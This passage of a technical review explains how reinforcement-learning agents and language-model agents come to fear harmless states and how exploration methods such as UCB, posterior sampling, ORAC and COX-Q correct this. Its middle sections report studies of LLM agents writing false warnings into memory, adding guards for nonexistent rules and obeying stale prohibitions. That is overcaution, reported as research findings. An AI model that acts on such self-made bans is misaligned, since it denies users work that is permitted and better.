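Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states in what they call a flashbulb memory, after the vivid memories people keep of shocking events. It adds a surcharge to the cost of any state that resembles a stored one:

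total cost = observed cost + β × resemblance to stored unsafe states

The factor β falls when the critic overestimates the cost and rises when the critic underestimates it. A further discount shrinks β with each update, so the added cost fades over time.

The memory holds unsafe states collected by the policy from the previous round of training, so the false collapse would disappear from it soon after the robot moved to the corridor. The cost critic might still predict a high cost for the bridge, however, and the correction for overestimates would probably not lower it. MICE judges whether an estimate is too high by comparing it with the costs on trips made under the current policy, and a robot that uses the corridor makes no trips over the bridge. The proof that the estimates converge to the correct values also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

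In tests on eight simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE greatly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the comparison methods, or more. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Fixed surcharges worked less well, and a surcharge of 5 led to more violations than one of 3, so MICE's benefit did not come simply from making the agent more cautious.

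The cost signals in these tests contained no errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may be noisy, and they suggest storing a state only if its expected total cost exceeds a threshold, so that one outlier has less influence. This could prevent a single false reading from adding a state to the memory if the robot had enough safe crossings of that state to offset it.

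## Language-model agents that write false warnings to themselves

A neural network can lose a false fear when later training changes the parameters that produce it. Agents built on language models often keep their parameters fixed while they work and store the lessons from each run in a file of written notes. Software copies notes from this file into the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. A note such as "the bridge collapses, take the corridor" keeps its exact wording until someone edits or deletes it, and a new session of the model reads it with no memory of the trip that led to it.

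### How agents store lessons as text

Reflexion, an early system of this kind, has the model write a short reflection after each attempt and adds it to later prompts. A newer one, ReasoningBank, works as follows:

1. When a run ends, the system labels it a success or a failure.
2. The model receives a record of the run and one of two instructions. After a success, it extracts what worked. After a failure, it has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future.
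3. The model writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a line on when to use it and some advice.
4. The system adds stored items to the prompts of later runs.

The failure instruction is written as if a failed run always contains a mistake. If a good choice failed by chance, there may be nothing to correct, but the model still has to produce a lesson.

A phantom danger can persist in a language-model agent's memory file if the model writes a false warning, later sessions obey it, nobody checks it, and it stays in the file. Most experiments cover only one or two of these conditions.

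### A lesson from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a chance failure can lead to a lesson that changes the next decision. The experiment used 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%, so one more failure by the better tool would not have made it the worse choice.

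In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and the tool failed with a temporary error. The model under test wrote a lesson from this run, using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's failure instruction. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the earlier run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Other sessions read the same log and result, but with an irrelevant note or a lesson the model had written after a success instead of this lesson.

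Across 11 models, readers with the failure lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% for readers with either the irrelevant note or the success lesson. The failure lesson had almost no effect on readers who learned that the previous run had succeeded, who chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. The lesson therefore led readers to choose the worse tool more often when combined with news of a recent failure, although they already had every observation it contained.

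Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the choice depended on the last result with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. After a failure and a success, the rates were 11.6% and 0.1% with the lesson, and 0.4% and 0.1% with the note, so the effect is

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

In a mirror-image test, where the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to succeed, the effect was only 0.2 points. The lessons led to needless avoidance far more often than to misplaced trust. This asymmetry in how errors arise adds to the slower correction of underestimates. One possible reason is that the failure instruction encourages a change of action, while after a lucky success the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. Another is that the scripted agent gave a reason for the good choice but not for the bad one. Nakayashiki did not test these explanations.

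In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect measures clear mistakes. The two halves used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference.

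Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a failure lesson, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether a model did worse because it wrote poor lessons or because it interpreted them poorly.

Some lessons were reasonable advice that the reader applied in the wrong situation. In a backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other tool if the first one failed during a run, but the next session applied this at the start of a new run and began with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 called the historical success rate a "weak tie-break" in one lesson, which cast doubt on the log that could have corrected the reader. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one failure in eight runs was normal and recommended keeping the same tool. The study did not count how often each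 kind of lesson occurred.

### Changing the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. One was a three-sentence note with instructions to judge the decision by the information available beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence for or against it, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. With this note, the model chose the worse tool after a chance failure 7.5% of the time, down from 11.6%. The other change replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one that let the model write that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%.

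The table shows this rate for the six models with the largest effects.

| Model | Original instruction | With added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
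| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |

Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the experiment was due to chance, so it is unknown whether the new instructions would suppress a warning about a tool that had really broken.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 followed their own failure lessons much more often than they followed planted orders. When the memory contained only an unexplained order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 answers.

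The experiment measured how a lesson affects a single choice, not repeated avoidance, and the chosen tool never ran. An agent that kept working might return to the better tool, because the worse one fails in 30% to 50% of runs and each failure could produce a lesson against using it. The robot's corridor, by contrast, always gives the expected reward.

### Warnings without a failure, and warnings without a check

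A model can also invent a warning when nothing has gone wrong. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve the software around a game-playing agent by choosing guards that block illegal moves. The models saw records of games in which every move was legal and labeled legal. In some sets of games, a square came up repeatedly by chance, which broke no rule but resembled the kind of repetition that some real board games have rules about. The models added a guard enforcing a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs with this pattern and in none of 60 without it. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

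The false guard disappeared when the instruction no longer assumed that the games contained failures. It also disappeared when an added sentence stated that the rules were complete. However, when Wang and colleagues ran a repeated process that could add guards but never remove them, the guard appeared in 11 of 60 trials within four rounds, even with a neutral instruction. It stayed because of this design, and in a separate test, models that were free to remove guards deleted it 88% of the time when they reviewed it. Because the guard blocked no legal move, the experiment shows how a false warning can arise and remain, but not how obeying one would harm an agent.

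An agent may not check the evidence behind a warning even when it can. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line memories and let them open the source records of only two. One memory prohibited a type of discount that had once driven customers away. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the memory still contained it.

In the two main runs, the models opened the record behind the prohibition in only 20% to 23% of episodes. When the same memory contained no prohibition, they opened its record in 67% to 73%. They followed the withdrawn prohibition in about three quarters of episodes, but in all 69 episodes where they opened the record and found the withdrawal, they followed the new record. The errors therefore came from not opening the record, and this depended on how many records the models could open. When they could open four instead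 of two, they opened the relevant one 88.7% of the time.

When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the model the relevant record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, but this required knowing which warning was out of date. In a test with three prohibitions, a general instruction to prioritize memories that limit an available option raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Adding the date of the latest record to each memory made no measurable difference. The experimenter wrote both the prohibition and its withdrawal, so the study shows what happens when a warning is out of date, but not how often this occurs in practice.

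### One failed combination

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that comes closer to the full loop. The benchmark consists of 20 text games with hidden rules, and agents play each game several times. In one, GemForge, players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. The agent used Claude Opus 5 and EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's guiding prompt between games.

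The agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. The prompt from the fifth game included a rule never to fuse second-tier or third-tier gems, although the agent had tried only jade with opal. At least one of the forbidden combinations would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in the five games, where the best possible score was 791.

This sequence includes a single failure, a written ban on untested actions and a low score that stops improving. But the score had already levelled off by the third game, so the ban in the fifth game's prompt may have kept the agent on a poor strategy without causing it to adopt that strategy. Li and colleagues present the case as an illustration and caution that it does not show that condensing experience into rules lowers performance overall.

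The wider results are also mixed. With Kimi K3, agents that kept complete records of earlier games improved by 16.9 points on a scale where 100 is the reference score, compared with 1.8 for EvoTest. With Claude Opus 5, they improved by 11.4 points and EvoTest by 9.4, but EvoTest had the higher average score. Access to the original evidence does not always prevent a false ban. In another run, an agent that could still consult its earlier games responded to a failed fusion with the rule "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

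Models don't reliably learn from experience alone to avoid things that have failed before. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier experiences changed how 17 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, first responded to a later task without a reminder. The models scored 75.0% when they had to learn a preference but only 17.6% when they had to hold back from something. A written rule might therefore cause avoidance where experience alone would not, but agents with added memory systems did not consistently do better in this study.

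### When training changes the weights

Developers also train language-model agents with reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Two studies show how such an agent can stop collecting useful evidence, or stop trying a better action, without having written itself a warning.

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that required asking questions before answering, such as diagnosing a patient. The reward depended only on the final result. Scores often rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative.

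The researchers attribute this to two weaknesses that sustain each other. A model that makes poor use of answers gains little from a good question, so training gives good questions little credit. A model that asks poor questions gets few useful answers to learn from. If I measures how informative the questions are and C how well the model uses the answers, then one training step in the locked state improves them by at most about

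- ηαC for the questions
- η(β₁I + β₂C) for the use of answers

where η is the step size and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. When I and C are both small, progress is slow. The result gives a minimum time to escape, so it doesn't make escape impossible.

To see how much the trained model relied on the patient's answers, the researchers replaced every answer with "Unknown". This lowered the score by 10.75 points before training and by 5.5 points after. A measure of how closely the model stuck to its first judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. The smaller drop could partly reflect better use of the initial case description, but the two results suggest that the model came to rely less on new evidence.

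Zou and colleagues weakened the lock by giving extra credit to steps that produced new information or improved the model's beliefs, and less to steps that did the opposite. This raised the success rate on one task from 18% to 80%. The tasks involved no danger, so the study shows how an agent can lose the evidence that would correct it, but not how it comes to fear a harmless state.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied actions that an agent rarely tries. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. On 5% of chests the key never works, but a hammer does. On the other chests, each try with the key fails 20% of the time, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

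The reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each puzzle several times and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. When the switch after two failures appeared in one in 23 decisions in the initial training games, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. It kept earning rewards with the key, and the small probability it gave the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

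However, reinforcement learning does not always favour the familiar action. When the model had seen the switch often enough beforehand, training raised its probability of choosing the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when trying the key again is better, training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10%.

The researchers could predict whether a run would learn the switch by estimating how many groups would contain at least one successful switch. A run had an even chance of learning it with about 35 such groups, though this threshold is specific to the puzzles and the training method. Suppose a robot learned this way in groups of 16 attempts and crossed the bridge on one attempt in 1,000. Only 1.6% of groups would contain a crossing. If the same threshold applied, the robot would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts, to reach it. With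 four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 puzzle runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

In one run, a model never tried the alternative tool, the hammer, on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that the model had learned from its successes on the other obstacles a general habit of switching.

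## Correcting the belief by returning to the feared state

The most direct way to correct a phantom danger is to return to the feared state, because every safe crossing gives the robot more evidence that its estimate for the bridge is wrong. Exposure therapy relies on the same principle. Exploration schemes differ in how they decide when to return, which determines how soon a false belief is corrected and how much harm the agent suffers if the danger is real.

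### Random exploration

An ε-greedy robot returns to the bridge by chance. With ε at 0.1, it crosses on 5% of trips. A CVaR robot needs 400 crossings to outweigh one false collapse, which at that rate takes about 8,000 trips, or 32 years.

The wait is far longer when the feared state lies several choices away. Suppose the robot has to take three low-rated turns in a row to reach the bridge, each with a probability of 5%. It then gets there on one trip in 8,000, and 400 crossings take about 3.2 million trips. Even a robot that compares averages, which needs only 11 good crossings, would take 88,000 trips. (These waiting times are calculations from the numbers of the example and don't come from a published study.)

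If the danger is real, random exploration keeps exposing the robot to it. With a bridge that collapses on one crossing in ten, the robot causes a collapse about once every 200 trips, no matter how many collapses it has already recorded. If a collapse destroys the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is below 1%.

Designers often let ε shrink over time to limit this damage, but this also postpones the correction. If ε falls as 1/t, where t is the trip number, a robot that logged the false collapse on its tenth trip needs about 36 billion trips on average to make 11 random crossings. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) add that no schedule of this kind is slow enough for every environment, because some events may become visible only at ever longer intervals.

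### Optimism about neglected options

Upper confidence bounds replace chance with a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried. The agent picks the option with the highest index,

index = average reward + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of trips so far, counting the one about to start, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and c sets the strength of the optimism. While the robot stays in the corridor, n stands still for the bridge and t keeps rising, so the bonus grows.

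Suppose c is 10, the ten logged crossings were the robot's first ten trips, and the corridor gets no bonus because the robot already knows its reward. The bridge's average is 0 after the false collapse.

| Trip | Bonus for the bridge | Index of the bridge | Corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 5 | Corridor |
| 12 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5 | Corridor |
| 13 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5 | Bridge |

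The crossing on trip 13 goes well and raises the average to 0.9. The index is now about 5.8, and the robot keeps crossing. The false alarm diverted it for two days.

If the bonus had not grown after trip 11, the bridge's index would have stayed at 4.90 and the robot would never have returned. Banihashem and colleagues proved a general version of this result for the customers in their model, who add √(η/n) to a product's average. If η is fixed, the probability of permanent failure is exponentially smaller for larger values of η but never zero. UCB1, the standard algorithm of this type, avoids permanent failure because its η grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

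Only some of the customers need to be optimistic. If a fraction q of them are, the loss from their experiments grows by at most a factor of about 1/q, and everyone who reads the reviews benefits. In a fleet of robots with a shared log, a few optimistic robots could therefore lead the rest to use the bridge again.

The right value of c depends on how widely rewards vary. If the false collapse had come on the first crossing, the average would be −90, and with c at 10 the robot would need about e⁹⁰ trips before the bonus closed the gap. For rewards that span 100 points, the usual UCB1 setting is a c of about 141, and the robot would then retry the bridge immediately.

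A large bonus makes the robot very slow to avoid a real danger. On the bridge that collapses one time in ten, whose true average is 0, a robot with c at 10 makes about 22 crossings in its first year and only nine more in the following nine years. With c at 141, the setting that guarantees recovery from a very bad start, it crosses every day for about 7,100 trips, including about 710 collapses, before it begins to favor the corridor.

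*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* proposes optimism that the agent pays for only at the beginning. For options that either succeed or fail, the agent stays greedy but ranks them by

(successes + α) / (trials + β)

where α and β stand for imaginary successes and trials. The agent may still abandon the best option for good, but this becomes exponentially less likely as α and β grow, while the time it spends on inferior options increases. In simulations over a limited number of rounds, well-chosen values did at least as well as leading exploration methods.

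The same idea would have protected the robot, because eleven imaginary crossings worth 10 each would have kept the bridge's average at 5.2 after the false collapse, above the corridor's value. But if the bridge collapsed on every tenth crossing, the robot would leave after the second collapse instead of the first. Imaginary crossings also don't help a robot that has already left, because its estimate doesn't change while it avoids the bridge.

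### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, sets how often the agent retests a danger by how uncertain the agent is. Before each trip, the robot picks one model at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and takes the best route under that model. The robot therefore crosses the bridge with the probability it assigns to the bridge being the best route.

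The robot that allows for one false collapse in a thousand crossings, and that started with even odds, now believes the bridge is sound with a probability of about 2.5%, so it crosses on about one trip in 40. Each good crossing raises the odds that the bridge is sound by 11%, which makes the next crossing more likely. The probability rises above 50% after 36 good crossings, which take about 420 trips on average if no further false alarm occurs. With random exploration at 5%, the same number of crossings would take 720 trips.

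If the bridge is dangerous, the same mechanism quickly makes the robot cross less often. Another recorded collapse divides the odds that the bridge is sound by 100, so a collapse on the first retest would reduce the crossing rate from one trip in 40 to about one in 3,900.

Posterior sampling has a further advantage when the feared state is several steps away. The agent follows one sampled model for a whole episode, so it takes the entire route that is best under that model. A robot that gives the route a 2.5% chance of being best makes all three unlikely turns on one trip in 40, compared with one in 8,000 under ε-greedy.

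Posterior sampling would also get a CVaR robot to test the bridge, although such a robot otherwise never tests a danger it considers more than 5% likely. Once the robot has drawn the model in which the bridge is sound, it treats that model as true, and the bridge then has both the better CVaR and the better average. A designer who adds posterior sampling therefore also overrides part of the caution that CVaR was meant to provide.

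A dogmatic prior slows all of this down. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed a special case in which the true model starts with a probability of p. They proved that when p is small, the worst-case regret after T rounds is of the order of

√(T / p)

A prior probability 100 times smaller therefore makes the worst-case loss about ten times larger. If the robot were 99% sure that crossing leads to permanent ruin, it would still test the bridge about once in 100 trips, and one safe return would refute the belief. If its odds in favor of ruin were a million to one, it would wait about a million trips. As Cohen and colleagues explain, experience can't reduce a Bayesian agent's probability for the true model to zero, but a probability that starts at zero stays there. A robot that considers its sensor infallible assigns zero probability to the model in which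 the bridge is sound, so it never draws that model.

### Exploration for risk-averse agents

A bonus on the average reward doesn't match the objective of a CVaR agent, which judges an action by its worst outcomes. The method that Keramati and colleagues introduced in 2019, which shifts probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, fits this objective better. For each action, it lowers the measured cumulative distribution by

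c / √n

and stops at zero. The agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR under the altered distribution.

In the robot's log, the collapse, valued at −90, has a probability of 10%. With c at 0.31, ten crossings lower that probability by 9.8 percentage points, to 0.2%. The bridge's CVaR at the 5% level then rises from −90 to about 6, and the robot crosses the next morning.

The shift depends only on n, so waiting does not enlarge it. With c at 0.1, it removes 3.2 points, the CVaR stays at −90, and the robot never goes back. The higher optimism setting works badly on a bridge that collapses once in a hundred crossings. The corridor has the better CVaR there, but the robot would need about 1,700 crossings, with some 17 collapses, before the shift became small enough for it to detect this.

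Keramati and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with an agent that chose insulin doses after meals. They tuned it on one patient and evaluated it on three others. Compared with ε-greedy exploration, it lowered the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar from 11.2% to 4.2% in one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% in another and from 3.3% to 1.7% in the third. Optimism reduced harm here because the agent reached a good policy sooner. They limit the method to outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". Each simulated patient is also reset after every episode.

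*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) uses the same kind of shift for the entropic risk measure, which weights outcomes exponentially. It proves that the agent's optimistic values do not fall below the true optimum if the measurements are accurate to within the assumed margin. A falsely recorded collapse can break that condition, because the margin covers only chance variation, not a broken sensor.

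An optimistic agent can also explore the wrong place if it confuses noisy rewards with unfamiliar ones. *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a chain of five states with a reward at each end. The left end gave about 10 every time, while the right end gave either about 5 or about 13, averaging 9. An existing agent with a bonus for variable returns kept choosing the right end and gathered too little experience of the left end to estimate its value properly. By the time the agent began to explore elsewhere, after about 20,000 steps, its bonus had faded.

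Cho and colleagues replaced constant optimism with a random attitude to risk. At every step, their agent draws new weights for the quantiles of the return distribution and picks the action with the highest weighted average, so it sometimes favors risky actions and sometimes avoids them. In the chain, this agent learned the rewards at both ends accurately and took the best action more often than the optimistic agent.

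For the robot, the weighted average of the ten logged crossings is 10 − 10w, where w is the weight on the false collapse and averages 1. The robot crosses whenever it draws a w below 0.5. However, the random variation in w shrinks slightly faster than 1/t, and once its size is below one half, w can no longer be below 0.5. If the variation started at 50, this would happen after about 100 trips. If the bridge opened later than that and the robot then logged its ten crossings, it would never cross again.

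The researchers prove that the expected returns converge to the risk-neutral optimum when the estimates for all states and actions are updated at every step. An agent that avoids the bridge gets no data for updating its estimate of crossing it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery from a phantom danger. The method is also unsuitable for a designer who wants a cautious final policy, because it aims for the best average return.

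### Optimism about both reward and cost

McCarthy and colleagues designed their agent ORAC for the paralysis they had seen in the maze, where a risk-averse agent took neither path to the goal. ORAC keeps a cautious policy for later use and explores with a bolder version of it. The bolder version raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate according to how much several critics disagree:

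optimistic cost = mean of the critics' estimates − β × their standard deviation

ORAC lowers the estimated risk when critics disagree, whereas the rule that Guo and colleagues use raises it. For the four critics that gave an estimated risk of collapse of 7.5% under that rule, ORAC's rule gives 0 with β at 1. ORAC also gives cost less weight in its exploration when the optimistic cost is below the limit, and it restricts how far an exploratory action can depart from the cautious policy.

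The maze had a cost limit of 5. The long path always cost 4, while the short path cost 2 without a guard and 20 with one. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, the existing risk-averse agent learned the long path in 60% of its ten training runs, and ORAC learned it in all of them. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, the rates were 30% for the existing agent and 80% for ORAC.

These results are the most direct evidence in this group that optimism can help a risk-averse agent correct an exaggerated cost estimate. But they also depend on a small extra reward that the designers placed in one corner of the maze because agents in early experiments did not explore the long path enough. In a building-energy simulation, ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299, while the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes rose only from 700 to 703, within the limit of 720.

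ORAC lowers its estimate of risk only when its critics disagree. If all of the robot's critics learned from the same log and put the risk of collapse at 10%, their standard deviation would be zero and the optimistic estimate would also be 10%. ORAC can therefore correct an overestimate that comes from scarce data more easily than one that comes from a false record. McCarthy and colleagues also say that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration.

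### COX-Q and the cost budget

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried to keep the benefits of this optimism while limiting the accidents during training. Their agent, COX-Q, chooses an exploratory action as follows:

1. It starts from the action its current policy prefers and compares the critics' average cost estimate with the limit d.
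2. If the estimate is within the limit, it moves the action towards a higher optimistic reward.
3. If the estimate is above the limit, it looks for a direction that does not lower the optimistic reward or raise the optimistic cost.
4. If a full step would push the average cost estimate over the limit, it shortens the step. If the estimate is already over the limit and the step would raise it further, the step is zero.
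5. It adjusts the maximum step to keep the average cost of recent training data near d.

For a step that raises the estimated cost from within the limit, the length is

min(full step, (d − estimated cost) / rise in estimated cost per unit of step)

Suppose the robot can choose how far to drive onto a 10-metre bridge and believes the risk rises by one percentage point per metre. With a limit of 5%, the rule lets it aim for the middle. If the first five metres hold and its critic lowers the risk estimate for the rest, it can aim further the next day. At the original fork, however, the robot can only take the corridor or attempt a full crossing, which it rates at 10%. With only these choices, a phantom danger rated above the limit can stay untested unless random noise in the agent's actions leads it there.

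COX-Q's critics predict the distribution of costs, and the method can discard the lowest predictions to counter underestimates. In running tasks with a speed limit, it earned high rewards and kept costs near or below the budget for most of training, while each competing method of the same type exceeded the budget in at least one task. In navigation tasks, where accidents were rarer, COX-Q exceeded the budget early in training because its critics underestimated the cost. Its exploration rule made little difference there because the directions of reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps.

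The researchers also trained a simulated car in three traffic situations, then ran 2,000 test drives in each. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, an earlier method that relies on conservative cost estimates, and with a combination of ORAC's exploration rule and COX-Q's critics. An unsafe event means the car crashed or left the road, and a timeout means the drive took more than 60 seconds.

| Situation | Measure | CAL | ORAC rule | COX-Q |
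|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
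| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as the ORAC rule, and almost no timeouts. CAL was the safest of the three during training but had more test collisions. The ORAC agent had the most accidents while learning to overtake, yet it also became the most hesitant driver, with 887 timeouts. More contact with danger does not necessarily make an agent's estimate of danger more accurate. However, Li and colleagues trained each method only once in this simulator, and a timeout doesn't show that the car was avoiding something harmless.

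### The objection that exploration finds real dangers too

An agent can't tell from its estimate whether a danger is real or phantom before it returns to the feared state, so any method that corrects false alarms by revisiting such states will also lead it into real dangers. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this objection for asymptotically optimal agents, which in any environment a computer program could describe eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because for any course of action it stops testing, some environment in that class offers a better reward for taking it.

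If the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, and each attempt has at least a fixed chance of succeeding, then endless experimentation makes its destruction certain eventually. Otherwise, the opportunities must stop. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to harm itself. By their theorem, either destruction or incapacitation happens with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the agent can't secure nearly maximal rewards forever, though Cohen and colleagues say the result holds for all known agents of this kind even without that assumption.

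Under the theorem's definition, an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from there. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that considers only two kinds of bridge, because such a robot can stop testing once it has enough evidence. The theorem shows that no agent can have a guarantee against every phantom danger in every environment and remain safe, so designers have to give up some of the guarantee or some of the safety.

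A risk budget limits predicted collapses but slows recovery. For example, the robot could be allowed to cross as often as it likes, as long as it expects no more than one collapse a year based on its own log. After n crossings with one recorded collapse, the predicted risk is 1/n, so it may make n crossings a year. It starts at ten a year and crosses more often as good crossings accumulate. A CVaR robot would recover in just under four years, compared with 31 under ε-greedy. If the bridge really collapses one time in ten, the estimate stays near 10% and the robot suffers about one collapse a year, slightly fewer than with ε-greedy.

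This works only if the designers can tolerate some collapses. If a collapse would destroy the robot and the designers accept a 1% chance of a collapse per year, the same recovery takes about 370 years. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in the driving tests, where they set the cost limit close to zero. They had to switch off the automatic adjustment of the step because it would have ended the optimistic exploration.

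Reversible trials reduce the harm of each visit instead of the number of visits. Many theoretical results assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption excludes the failures that matter most in the real world, but a designer can sometimes make it true for a particular test. A slack safety rope leaves the robot's full weight on the bridge and catches the robot only if the bridge gives way, so a safe crossing is still good evidence that the bridge is safe. With 100 trips left, making a fatal collapse survivable nearly doubles the risk of collapse that a robot will accept to test the bridge. The CVaR robot's threshold stays below 5%, so even with the rope it may need to be told to cross.

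Designers can also order the tests from mild to severe, as therapists do when they introduce a patient to a feared situation gradually. The robot could drive onto the first metre, then cross empty, and carry its normal load only after both tests had gone well. These tests would probably expose a badly weakened bridge at a stage where the damage is small. But a mild test is informative only if a dangerous bridge would respond to it differently from a sound one. The mice learned little about the risk of long visits from short ones, and a bridge that fails only under a full load will pass every test with an empty robot.

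## Correcting the belief without entering the feared state

An agent can also look for evidence outside the feared state by measuring similar states nearby, using other agents' records, running a simulator or asking somebody who knows more. This evidence is informative only if it has a known link to the feared state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, the agent can't tell which is which, and the robot in the corridor has the same problem.

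### Extending the safe set

One possible link is smoothness. If danger changes only gradually from one state to the next, a good reading in one state also clears its neighbours. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm on this idea, SafeMDP, and tested it on a simulated rover exploring unknown terrain. The rover starts from a few states that somebody has vouched for and adds a state s to its safe set if

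l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

for some state s′ already in the set. Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of how safe s′ is, d is the distance between the two states, and h is the lowest acceptable safety. L is the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast safety can change with distance. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for every state, with a margin of uncertainty, from measurements elsewhere.

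The rover then visits safe states where a good reading could extend the set of safe states, starting with the most uncertain. It enters a state only if it can get there and back through safe states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen tolerance, without entering an unsafe state.

Suppose the robot can choose its speed on the bridge. It made its ten logged crossings, including the false collapse, at 10 km/h, and an engineer has vouched for a crossing at 1 km/h. The bridge is safe at any speed at which it sways by no more than 10 cm, and the sway changes by at most 2 cm for each km/h. A crossing therefore clears every speed for which

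measured sway + 2 × difference in speed ≤ 10

The table shows what happens on two bridges, both of which are safe at 10 km/h.

| Bridge | Speed tried | Sway measured | Highest speed cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at every speed up to 10 km/h | 1 km/h | 2 cm | 5 km/h |
| | 5 km/h | 3 cm | 8.5 km/h |
| | 8.5 km/h | 4 cm | 11.5 km/h |
| Unsafe between 6 and 7 km/h | 1 km/h | 2 cm | 5 km/h |
| | 5 km/h | 8 cm | 6 km/h |
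| | 6 km/h | 10 cm | 6 km/h |

On the first bridge, three slow crossings suggest that the feared speed, 10 km/h, is safe. Under the assumed limit of 2 cm, the sway at that speed can be at most 7 cm, so either the recorded collapse or the limit is wrong. SafeMDP has no step for discarding such a record. It assumes measurement errors average out to zero, so it would treat the false collapse as an ordinary reading and lower its estimates for nearby speeds. An engineer would have to notice the contradiction and delete the record.

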